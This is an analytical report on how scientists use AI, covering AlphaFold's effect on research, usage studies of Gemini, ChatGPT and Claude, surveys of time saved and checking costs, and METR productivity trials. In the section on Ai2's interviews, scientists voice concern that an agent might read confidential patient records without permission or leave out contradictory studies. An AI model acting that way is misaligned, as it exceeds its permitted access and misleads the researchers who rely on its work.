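AlphaFold 2 offers the clearest evidence of what a specialized model does for science because it arrived suddenly. Working out one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later it had added structures for nearly every known protein, more than 200 million.

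Hill and Stein examined whether AlphaFold's predictions replaced experiments. They counted the structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline. Near the end of the period, more than 60% of deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

Some of this may be habit, since structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for. But the predictions also have gaps. Hill and Stein cite a comparison estimating that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places "very confidently" are meaningfully misplaced. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, when researchers may want to know what shape it takes with a drug attached.

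The way scientists ran the experiments did change. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. The easiest way to do this, called molecular replacement, starts from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used it about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar structure in the archive than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was below 10 points. Among experiments that used molecular replacement and named a starting structure, over half of those on proteins with no similar archived structure started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of the others.

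This is much closer to what economists call complementarity, because a new tool made an existing method work where it had often failed. But the tool complemented laboratory work, and the result isn't evidence about LLMs.

Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on other research by comparing two groups among 546,646 proteins. About 8% already had an experimental structure in 2021, so AlphaFold added little to what scientists knew about them, while it gave the rest their first structure. After the release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that something else caused the shift.

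Because these figures are relative, they can't show whether scientists did more protein research in total or moved from one set of proteins to another. The solved proteins also started with at least nine times as many papers each as the others, so even a large percentage gain for the others can mean few papers per protein.

Hill and Stein found no significant shift in early drug research towards the newly predicted proteins. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step towards a drug. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such tests secret. Hill and Stein suggest that a structure alone is not enough to start a drug programme, because researchers must first establish what the protein does and how it contributes to disease. In *AlphaFold*, Google DeepMind's own five-year account, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) write that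 the model has accelerated the pace of science. The independent evidence better supports the narrower claim that it widened the range of proteins scientists study.

*The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited peers to incorporate AlphaFold 2 successfully into their research, and that the citation gap between the two groups widened.

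### Specialized AI against older methods

Few of the other models in the inventory are likely to have had an effect like AlphaFold's. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) gives a broader picture, although it is not fully independent of the Google study, since Thompson worked on both. It draws on 2,507 comparisons from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025 across 27 disciplines. Each comparison tests two methods on the same problem and reports their performance and the computation they required.

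"AI in Science: Early Insights" sorts methods into three families: AI, traditional statistics and scientific computing. AI here means neural networks. Traditional statistics includes regression and also random forests, which many people would call machine learning. Scientific computing means simulations built on physical or mathematical laws, such as conventional weather models.

| Result when AI replaces the older method | Traditional statistics | Scientific computing |
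|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |
| Average computing cost | about 10 times higher | about 614 times lower |

Specialized models usually need more computing than statistical methods but give better results. They need much less computing than simulations, though about half the time they are somewhat less accurate. In one example, a neural network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, while the average error rose from 18% to 22%.

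The share of cases where AI was both better and cheaper than simulations rose from 22% before 2012 to almost 50% in 2020–2024. The share where it was both worse and more expensive than statistical methods has stayed between a fifth and a quarter since 2016.

That last figure is striking because published comparisons probably make AI look better than it is. Researchers who develop a new model have reason to publish when it wins, and to compare it with a rival they have tuned less carefully. Only about half of the comparisons report cost, so the averages in the table's last row come from a smaller sample. This means the Google study can count a subfield as covered by a specialized model even when an older statistical method would work better and cost less.

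Results also vary by field. AI was both better and cheaper in 38% of comparisons in the earth and space sciences, but in only 8% in the life sciences, the field AlphaFold belongs to. Life scientists mostly compare AI with statistical methods, which are already cheap to run. But even in comparisons with statistical methods alone, AI was both better and cheaper less than half as often in the life sciences as it was on average.

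## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage studies found

Anthropic released a report on scientists' use of Claude on 5 November 2026, two months after Google's study, and OpenAI released one on ChatGPT on 16 November. Both cover only LLMs, so they can be used to check Google's results for Gemini but not for specialized models. The three studies seem at first to disagree, because quantitative analysis is the most common use of Gemini and Claude, while scientists use ChatGPT mostly to read and write.

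### 1,819 academics on ChatGPT

Google had to infer from a conversation whether its author was a scientist, but Liao and colleagues already knew because everyone in their sample had enrolled in ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a plan that gives academics free access to OpenAI's leading models. The pilot began in July 2026 and has since enrolled 20,000 researchers from 33 countries, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology site 智东西. *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), a report in the Arabic newspaper البيان, adds that the sample includes postdoctoral researchers and university faculty.

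These people sent more than 580,000 messages about science, or about 320 each, through ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. An automatic classifier labelled each message with a research activity, such as reading literature, writing code or analysing data. The researchers saw only the labels, not the messages or ChatGPT's answers. This protects unpublished work, but it also means that no human checked the labels. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports, citing *Nature*, that outside scientists objected to this.

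Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%. Zhicheng Lin, who studies how science works at Yonsei University in South Korea, said scientists still make fairly limited use of ChatGPT for data and software. More than a quarter of the scientists used it to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid AI in peer review.

Liao and colleagues studied how scientists use ChatGPT for ideas, and they distinguish exploring ideas from developing a question. Scientists who are exploring do not yet have a question, and they often let the AI propose what to investigate. For example, one might ask which aspects of coral bleaching nobody has studied well. Scientists who are developing a question typically supply the question or idea themselves, perhaps whether a particular gene helps corals survive heat, and ask the AI to refine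 or evaluate it.

According to 智东西, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had in 36% of all messages about ideas, gave it a specific question to help with in 35%, and asked it to come up with research questions in 23%. The other 6% fit none of these descriptions. Scientists therefore supplied the initial idea or question about three times as often as they asked ChatGPT for one.

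OpenAI's publicity for the study leads with a different number, the 68% of the scientists who used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Scientists counted if they sent only three such messages during the study, about 1% of the average total. The figure shows that most of these scientists have tried this, but it shows very little about how much they rely on it. Chris Liao has said that an important open question is how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

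Liao and colleagues also found that scientists followed up on about a third of requests on average, asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. The rate was highest for writing, at 38%, and was 34% for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

The follow-up rate is a poor measure of how carefully scientists check AI output. A programmer can check code by running it, without sending another message. A scientist who gets a useless answer may close the window. Many follow-ups on a draft are probably matters of taste, which would help explain why writing has the highest rate.

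The study compares use across seven fields (biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics) and three age groups (18–29, 30–39, and 40 and older). Age is a proxy for experience and responsibilities, which may affect what people need help with. Dividing 1,819 people by both field and age would leave an average of fewer than 90 per group, so findings about a single group, such as young physicists, would be imprecise.

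Expectations of how much AI will speed up discovery vary by field. The team asked 250 of the scientists to imagine a major discovery that would take ten years without AI. In mathematics and statistics, 31% thought AI would cut this to three years or less, compared with 28% in computing and 10% in engineering. If the respondents were split evenly among seven fields, each would have about 36, so the gap between mathematicians and engineers may be only seven or eight people. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction, since engineers often have to build and test something.

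Everyone in the sample chose to join an AI programme, so they probably use ChatGPT more than their colleagues do. The effect on what they use it for is harder to predict. They may also try AI on more kinds of task, which would make their concentration on reading and writing more surprising.

### 207,049 sessions on Claude

Anthropic's sample is closer in design to Google's. It covers 2 August to 30 September 2026 and contains 128,914 sessions on Claude's general-purpose products (Chat and Cowork) and 78,135 on Claude Code, its programming agent. All of the sessions come from personal subscriptions, so the sample excludes laboratories that use Claude through an institution's account. Anthropic also left out Claude Code sessions that a program started without a person taking part. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, describes the method.

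A language model classified each session as scientific research or not. A second classifier labeled each research session with one field, one subfield and one task. The researchers kept only these labels and published figures only for categories with enough different accounts.

The labels come from SciNet, a public dataset that Lukas Althoff, one of the report's lead authors, built with Cristian Alamos. It divides science into 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. Althoff and Alamos had an LLM write the task descriptions in the style of the US occupation catalogue O\*NET and checked them against several thousand papers and published laboratory protocols. SciNet also includes estimates of the hours researchers spend on each task per year. With these, Anthropic could check whether a task's share of scientists' Claude use was larger or smaller than its share of their working time.

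Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. The classifier chose the right field 83% of the time, the right subfield 74% and the right task 69%. About half of the transcripts still contained the wording of the correct label, which made the test too easy. Without those transcripts, task accuracy fell to 64%. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring this problem and publishing the lower number. Google's test of ATLAS also relied on artificial conversations.

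The classifier's error rate is one in three, but with 7,262 tasks to choose from, many of the errors are probably mix-ups between similar tasks, such as two ways of cleaning a dataset. These do no harm once the tasks are grouped into eight broad categories. When the team kept only the sessions that the classifier was confident about, the report's main correlations changed by no more than 0.04. This is somewhat reassuring, though a classifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

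The fields with the most sessions on Claude were computer science (11.9%), engineering (8.4%) and medicine (7.7%). Larger fields generally had more sessions, but researchers in mathematics, statistics, computer science and the social sciences used Claude more than expected for the size of their fields, while chemists and medical researchers used it less than expected. Use of Claude Code was far more uneven. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of Claude Code sessions, and specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% but accounted for 15.2%. Anthropic assigned fields by the subject of the research, so a biologist's code should count as biology and not inflate computer science's share.

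Four of the eight task categories account for about 80% of sessions. The first column below gives SciNet's estimate of how researchers divide their research time, excluding teaching, reviewing and other duties.

| Category | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
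| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The most common single task on both products was drafting a manuscript.

### Use follows capability

Anthropic claims that how well AI can do a task helps explain how much scientists use it for that task. The team had an LLM rate how well AI could in theory perform each task. For the top-rated fifth of tasks, scientists used Claude about twice as much, and Claude Code about four times as much, as the time they spend on those tasks would suggest. They hardly used either for the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical work. According to the report, the tasks AI does well stand out partly because they suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The method works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can with much code.

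An activity's importance is a much worse predictor of how much scientists use AI for it. The 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to research results, followed by data gathering. Both account for a smaller share of AI use than of research time. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sums up the finding: scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and less on the problems they consider hardest.

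Some of the link between capability and use is unsurprising, because the bottom of the ranking is full of physical tasks, such as collecting blood samples, that scientists would rarely ask a chatbot to do. A more informative test would measure whether capability still predicts use among tasks done at a computer. LLMs also produced both the capability scores and the session labels, and an LLM helped build the dataset behind the time estimates, so a shared misconception about what a task involves could produce a correlation by itself.

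The comparison with importance has another weakness. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the survey respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. The sessions lean heavily towards computing, especially on Claude Code. Immunologists and machine-learning researchers probably disagree about how much data gathering matters, so part of the gap between importance and use may come from comparing two different groups of people.

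Anthropic suggests several reasons why scientists use Claude so little for ideas. They may prefer to come up with their own, or think AI isn't good at it yet. Ideas may also come up during sessions that the classifier labelled as something else. If a scientist thinks of a new hypothesis while working on an analysis with Claude, the classifier will probably label the session as data analysis.

### The three datasets side by side

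| | Gemini (Codreanu and colleagues) | ChatGPT (Liao and colleagues) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Users of the Gemini app, AI Mode and the API | Academics on a free plan for researchers | Users with personal subscriptions |
| How the study identified scientists | From the content of interactions | By enrolment in the plan | From the content of sessions |
| Unit | A conversation or an API request | A message, with shares averaged over scientists | A session |
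| Size | About 360,000 interactions | Over 580,000 messages | 207,049 sessions |
| Period | 6–19 April 2026 | Summer 2026, from July | 2 August–30 September 2026 |
| Leading tasks | Quantitative analysis and modelling (about 42%), then communication and writing | Reading and learning (28%), writing and communication (27%) | Data analysis (34% on Claude, 48% on Claude Code), then writing (32% and 18%) |

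All three studies rank writing second, and it accounts for 27% of both ChatGPT messages and the pooled sessions from Claude and Claude Code. The studies differ on reading and analysis. Data analysis makes up 39% of the pooled Claude sessions, close to Gemini's 42%. On ChatGPT it is unlikely to reach 40%, because everything other than reading and writing, including code, analysis, ideas and administration, makes up only 45% of messages.

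Usage differs greatly between products, even within one company. The share of data analysis is 14 percentage points higher on Claude Code than on Claude. Ideas and hypotheses account for 2% of sessions on Claude Code, 4% on Claude and 8% on Claude Science, a version for researchers that Anthropic launched in June. Google's data include the API, which suits automated analysis. But OpenAI's data include Codex, so the lack of a programming tool does not explain the low share of analysis on ChatGPT. Scientists may also divide their work between companies. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* cites evidence that people use different models for different purposes. A physicist who reads papers with ChatGPT and analyses data with Claude Code would widen the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data.

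OpenAI's sample includes professors, who may leave much of the analysis to their students. Google and Anthropic identified scientists only by the content of their conversations. A request to explain a paragraph could come from anyone, so the two companies may have missed some of the reading. But they should then have missed much of the writing too, and writing has as large a share on Claude as on ChatGPT.

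The three studies differ in which tasks they include. OpenAI's "reading and learning" category is very broad, and presumably includes a biologist asking ChatGPT to explain an unfamiliar statistical method. Google's first filter removes educational interactions, so it may well discard the same request. Anthropic's sample covers only core research tasks and excludes sessions spent reviewing someone else's manuscript.

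OpenAI's study counts messages and Anthropic's counts sessions, so they can classify the same work differently. Suppose a scientist asks six short questions about a paper, requests one long analysis, and then sends three requests about the wording of the results. OpenAI would count six messages on reading, one on analysis and three on writing. Anthropic would count one session and probably label it data analysis. Messages are an especially odd measure for agents, since a single instruction can start hours of programming.

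The studies also calculate their percentages differently. Liao and colleagues average across scientists, while the Claude percentages are shares of all sessions, which gives heavy users more weight. If nine scientists each send 100 messages, 10 of them about analysis, and a tenth sends 900, all about analysis, then analysis makes up 55% of the group's messages but only 19% of the average scientist's. The average is better for describing a typical scientist, and the share of the total is better for describing overall use of the AI.

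The broad definition of reading fits the pattern best, because it would raise the measured amount of reading on ChatGPT without changing the balance between the other tasks. The effect of the product is the best documented. Determining how much each cause contributes would require applying the same task list and counting method to all three datasets, and no outsider has access to all three.

### What the studies agree on

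The finding on writing is the most solid result because it holds across three companies, two ways of finding scientists and three units of measurement. The studies also found that use is concentrated in a few categories. Two categories make up 55% of the average scientist's messages on ChatGPT and 66% of sessions on both Claude and Claude Code, and a single category makes up about 42% of scientific interactions with Gemini.

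Asking for ideas seems to be a small part of scientists' LLM use, even though many have done it at some point. This conclusion is less certain because it rests mainly on Anthropic's percentages, and ideas that arise in the middle of other work are easy to miss. The Claude data also show directly that scientists get much less help with gathering data than the time they spend on it would suggest. The Gemini results point the same way, since the leading uses can all be done at a desk.

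None of the three studies includes scientists who have tried AI and given up, or who use only another company's model. Each company examined its own customers with its own classifiers, and each sells the product whose usefulness is in question. Similar results from these studies are also weaker evidence than similar results from independent ones. LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their classifiers may well make the same mistakes, such as labelling anything that contains numbers as data analysis.

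In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real-world use, and that the analyses they publish often address the labs' own questions. Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude use and analyse the results, but it collected the data itself.

The research institute Ai2 went further in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, releasing the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its own tools for scientists, along with records of which citations people clicked and which reports they came back to days later. Anyone can relabel those queries with a different task list. But the queries can't show whether scientists use AI more for reading or for analysis, because Ai2's tools answer questions with cited reports, and a scientist with a spreadsheet to analyse would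 probably use a different tool.

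## What scientists said about use, time saved and checking

Chat logs show what scientists ask an AI to do, but not whether the answers save them time, so Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain. According to Sina, the respondents' fields included physics, computing, the life sciences, medicine and the social sciences.

### Who answered, and how often they use AI

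Of the respondents, 46.6% use AI intensively in their research, meaning every day. Another 30.6% use it frequently (weekly, according to Sina), 15.5% use it sometimes, and 7.2% rarely or never. These figures cover any form of AI, including coding assistants and specialized models as well as chatbots. They don't measure how much people use it in a day, so a daily user could be someone who asks a single question or someone who works with a programming agent all afternoon.

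As Hall points out, the 637 scientists came from online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small payment. If they were a random sample of scientists, the figure for daily use would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. But panel members probably spend more time at a computer than an ecologist in the field or a surgeon who does research between operations. Those who like AI may also be more willing to finish a long questionnaire about it.

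Even a modest bias would matter. If 35% of all scientists used AI every day, and daily users were 1.6 times as likely as other scientists to end up in the survey, they would make up 46% of the respondents, almost exactly the share the study found.

Weighting, the usual remedy for an unbalanced sample, would not correct for having too many AI enthusiasts. If a survey has too many biologists, researchers can give each biologist's answers less weight because official statistics show how many biologists there are, but no official statistic shows how many scientists are keen on AI. A sample with the right mix of fields and countries could still contain too many enthusiasts within each field.

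The same bias would affect the survey's other results. Daily users presumably save more time than occasional ones, so a sample with too many of them would overstate the average time saved. Comparisons between fields are less affected, since the bias may be similar in each, but the groups are small. If respondents were split equally among five fields, each field would have about 127 of them and a margin of error of nearly nine points.

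### The average time saved

About three-quarters of the respondents said AI saves them time. According to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), researchers who reported net time savings saved an average of about 6.9 hours a week. That average excludes the quarter who don't save time, but the study's abstract reads as if it covers all the scientists in the survey.

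If that quarter saves nothing, the average for everyone is

$$0.75 \times 6.9 + 0.25 \times 0 \approx 5.2 \text{ hours a week}$$

The overall average would be slightly lower if some respondents lose time by using AI. For example, if one in 20 loses two hours a week, the average falls by 0.1 hours. The best estimate is therefore about five hours per person for a typical group of the study's respondents, and seven for those who benefit. A few people who report saving 20 or 30 hours can also pull an average well above what most people save.

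Even five hours is a lot compared with what other workers have reported. Marginal Revolution's *AI-assisted time saved at work so far* (2025) quotes a survey-based estimate by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that generative AI saved 1.4% of all work hours. In a 40-hour week that is 34 minutes, about a ninth of what the scientists reported. Some of the gap is expected, because the estimate includes the many workers who didn't use AI and is more than a year older, when the tools were much weaker. The scientists' figure also includes specialized models. The panel probably had too many enthusiasts, which may explain some of the rest.

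### Where the hours go

The scientists said they spend most of the time they save on research. According to Sina, they use nearly 30% of the saved time to produce more, about 20% to run experiments and collect data, and about another 20% to attempt harder problems. Someone who saves 6.9 hours would spend about two hours producing more, 1.4 hours on each of the other two activities, and the remaining two hours on other things.

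These answers are plausible, but people tend to describe their own habits favourably, and scientists may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they spend the saved time on email. "More output" is also vague, since it could mean a second experiment that makes a result convincing or a second paper from the same data. The answer about harder problems fits poorly with another result, that nearly half of respondents said AI encourages them to choose safer projects.

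More than 80% of respondents said that their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years, and nearly 90% expected it to rise over the next three. This is weak evidence of AI's effect, because scientists often publish more as their careers advance and their groups grow, and many would probably have said the same before chatbots existed. Time saved with AI can't fully explain the reported rise, since more respondents reported higher output than reported saving time.

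In Liao and colleagues' survey of academics on OpenAI's free plan, 98% also expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. Because nearly everyone gave the same answer, the question is little help in working out who is benefiting or by how much.

### The verification tax

The study also asked how much of the saved time scientists spend checking what the AI produced. Codreanu calls this cost the verification tax. Among respondents who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall. (Gamble gives 88% for the first figure, which makes no practical difference.)

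These two numbers imply an average of at least 15.8%. The average would be that low if 46% spent exactly 25%, another 43% (89 minus 46) spent exactly 10%, and the remaining 11% spent nothing.

$$0.46 \times 25\% + 0.43 \times 10\% + 0.11 \times 0\% \approx 16\%$$

Sixteen percent of 6.9 hours is about 1.1 hours a week. The true average share is almost certainly higher, because 16% assumes that everyone is at the bottom of their range. If the three groups spend 40%, 17.5% and 5%, for example, the average is about 26%, or 1.8 hours.

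The 16% is a firm minimum for the average share, but the 1.1 hours is only an estimate, because people who save a lot of time may spend a larger or smaller share of it on checking than others do. For example, if one scientist saves 12 hours and spends 10% of that on checking, and another saves two hours and spends 30%, their average saving is seven hours and their average share is 20%. Multiplying those averages gives 1.4 hours of checking, but the two scientists actually spend 1.2 and 0.6 hours, an average of 0.9.

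The net time saved depends a good deal on whether respondents had already subtracted checking time from the savings they reported. Suppose an analysis used to take a scientist ten hours, and now takes two hours with AI plus one hour of checking. She could reasonably report saving either eight hours or seven. The table shows what each interpretation implies for the survey, using the minimum of 16%.

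| Average hours saved per week, after checking | Respondents had deducted checking | Respondents had not deducted it |
|---|---|---|
| Those who save time | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| All respondents | 5.2 | 4.4 |

With 26% in place of 16%, the last column falls to 5.1 and 3.8 hours.

The evidence on which column is right is mixed. THE Journal describes the savings as net, which favours the first column. But the same article says that researchers lose some of their gains to checking, and Codreanu describes people spending part of "the time that they're saving" on it. Both favour the second column. Respondents may also have disagreed among themselves.

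AI users in office jobs reported in a survey that they saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six hours checking the output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. The real saving is 11 hours if that figure already allows for those six, and less than five if it doesn't. Paul Leonardi, who co-authored the survey, believes that most people don't realize how much time they spend on the tools to get the savings they report. If scientists are similar, the lower figures in the table are closer to the truth.

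### Checking a proof, a script and a protein

Checking takes far more work in some fields than in others. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are the easiest to check, because a program such as Lean can confirm every step. The mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Code is harder to check, because a script can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. It might drop every patient with a missing blood test, without warning, and still produce a tidy graph. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes interviews with 14 scientists who programmed with AI. They checked the code mostly in informal ways, such as running it and looking at the output, reading it line by line, and asking the AI to explain it. Asking the AI is the weakest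 check, since if the AI got the task wrong, its explanation may still be convincing. The paper also cites a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two German research organizations, in which 43.2% used AI to write code, so these habits affect a lot of science.

Scientists tested code informally long before AI. Many write programs to explore data and work out what a program should do as they go, so they have no specification to test it against. Instead, they often check whether the results agree with the mathematics or with an experiment. This catches mistakes that produce absurd results more reliably than mistakes that produce plausible ones.

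A predicted protein function takes the most work of the three to check, because someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. According to Gamble, scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. Gamble adds that in physical fields, scientists check the model's output by running the experiment itself.

This makes the survey question hard for experimental scientists to answer, because a month of laboratory work can't be expressed as a fraction of seven hours a week. They probably counted only their desk checks, or only some of the laboratory work. If so, the verification tax understates the time needed to check AI output in the fields where checking is hardest. Codreanu does not expect better models to remove the tax completely, because replication, clinical testing and expert judgement are part of the scientific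 method.

Watching scientists work would give a better picture of checking than asking them to estimate it. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) took this approach with ten biologists who study how cells and molecules are arranged in tissue. The team recorded their screens and spoken comments as they analysed their own data with Anthropic's Claude Science. Claude Science provides explanations, the code it ran, and comments from a second AI that looks for errors. The team noted both whether each of these was available and whether the biologist consulted it. A survey answer about "time spent verifying" doesn't show whether someone read the code or glanced at a reassuring message from the second AI.

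### What scientists want to check

The scientists Ai2 interviewed about AI agents in 2026 wanted to check more than the final answer. Ai2 spoke to 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published on 25 November.

Several scientists said they compare AI answers with the original publications instead of trusting a summary. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that find only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. The second problem is much harder to detect. A scientist can look up a paper the AI cites, but to notice a missing one they have to know the literature already or search it again, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

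Researchers who use agents may also need to know how the work was done, including which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. Ai2 groups these concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A correct result can still be unusable, for example if the agent read confidential patient records without permission, or if nobody can reconstruct how it reached its conclusion.

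Some interviewees limited their use of AI because of concerns about learning rather than accuracy. One early-career biologist used it less while learning skills that they hoped to teach later. Another interviewee asked whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it. A count of hours saved would not include this lost learning, and its effects could take years to appear.

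Seventeen people are too few to show how common these views are, and they came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. Ai2 also develops AI tools for scientists and presents openness to inspection as a strength of its approach. Still, the interviews suggest that the verification tax could grow as scientists delegate more. A scientist who hands an agent a whole analysis has to check the choices it made along the way as well as the result, which is more work than checking one paragraph from a chatbot.

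To reduce that burden, Ai2 proposes that scientists help design the tests for agents. A test of literature reviews, for instance, could measure how often an agent overlooks contradictory evidence. Scientists could use the result to decide how much of that agent's work to check.

### Perceived and measured savings

All of the survey's figures for time saved depend on people comparing how long a task took with how long it would have taken without AI, which they find difficult. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran the best-known test of whether people can make this comparison.

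In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list tasks they needed to do on their own open-source projects. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI, and compared the times. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

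The data behind this famous result are less clear than the headline. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the same 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on which average effect is calculated. The figure was 34% without a correction for a chance difference between the tasks done with AI and those done without it. The share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%, because programmers did each task only once, with or without AI, and nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

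The trial is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

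METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because AI had become so useful that it distorted the experiment. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

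So one can't simply subtract 40 points from what scientists said in 2026. Their tools are much better than those of early 2025, and their work differs from that of METR's programmers, who were experts working on software they knew well. A biologist who writes a script twice a month has more to gain from an AI that programs fluently, but she is also less likely to spot its mistakes. Still, the first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

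### Faster work and more valuable work

People can also estimate the time saved correctly and still overstate the benefit. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about the value of their work.

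AI can save hours on a task without helping the project much, because it changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a scientist uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of nine. In a sense she has saved eight hours, but without AI she would never have made the chart, and her project may be hardly better for it. The Google survey's "hours saved" measures speed, so it could include many such hours.

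METR suspects that even the value estimates are too high. Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The survey's selection problem is even worse than Google's, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

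The scientists in the Google study reported smaller gains than the people METR surveyed. Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves 6.9 is doing what used to take 51.9 hours, a gain of about 15%, which is far below the lowest of METR's medians. This makes the seven hours easier to believe, although the two surveys asked different people different questions.

Neither survey accounts for mistakes that checking misses. Lijo argues that time saved means little unless one also counts the additional errors, and combines the two in a "break-even defect cost". If AI saves a laboratory 100 hours a year but two more errors get through, it is worth using as long as each error takes less than 50 hours to put right. A mislabelled axis takes minutes to fix, but an error that sends a doctoral student after a false lead for a year wastes far more time than the AI saved.

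Checking also limits how much AI can speed up work. Lijo calculates that on GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, people using GPT-5, a 2025 model, could work at most 3.6 times as fast if they reviewed every output. Reviewing alone took about 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so this limit would hold even if the model worked instantly. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they raise the limit only if people can safely check less or check faster.

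### Trials with scientists

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomized trial of AI with scientists, which measured revisions to papers rather than time saved. In 2024, the researchers randomly chose half of about 31,000 newly posted preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, and emailed their authors AI-generated feedback. They emailed nothing to the other authors. Over the next month, the authors who received feedback posted 12.55% more revisions than the others.

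The absolute effect was tiny, about one additional revision for every 200 papers, because few authors revise a preprint in any given month. Many may never have opened the email. The other half received no message, so some authors may have revised only because the email reminded them of their paper, although the team thinks this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The trial shows that AI feedback can change what scientists do, but revising a paper takes time, and nobody measured whether the feedback saved scientists time.

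Wang and colleagues found the effect mainly among authors outside English-speaking countries, where revisions rose by 19.9%. They found no detectable effect for papers with at least one contacted author in an English-speaking country. Google's survey of American and British scientists may therefore miss some of the people who gain most from AI feedback on their writing.

Studies closer to everyday research often rely on scientists' own estimates. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 climate scientists worked with an AI assistant and then estimated how many hours the same contribution would have taken without it. They also chose a speed-up from a list that jumped from "1x (No speedup)" to "2x–3x faster", so someone who was 30% faster had no accurate option.

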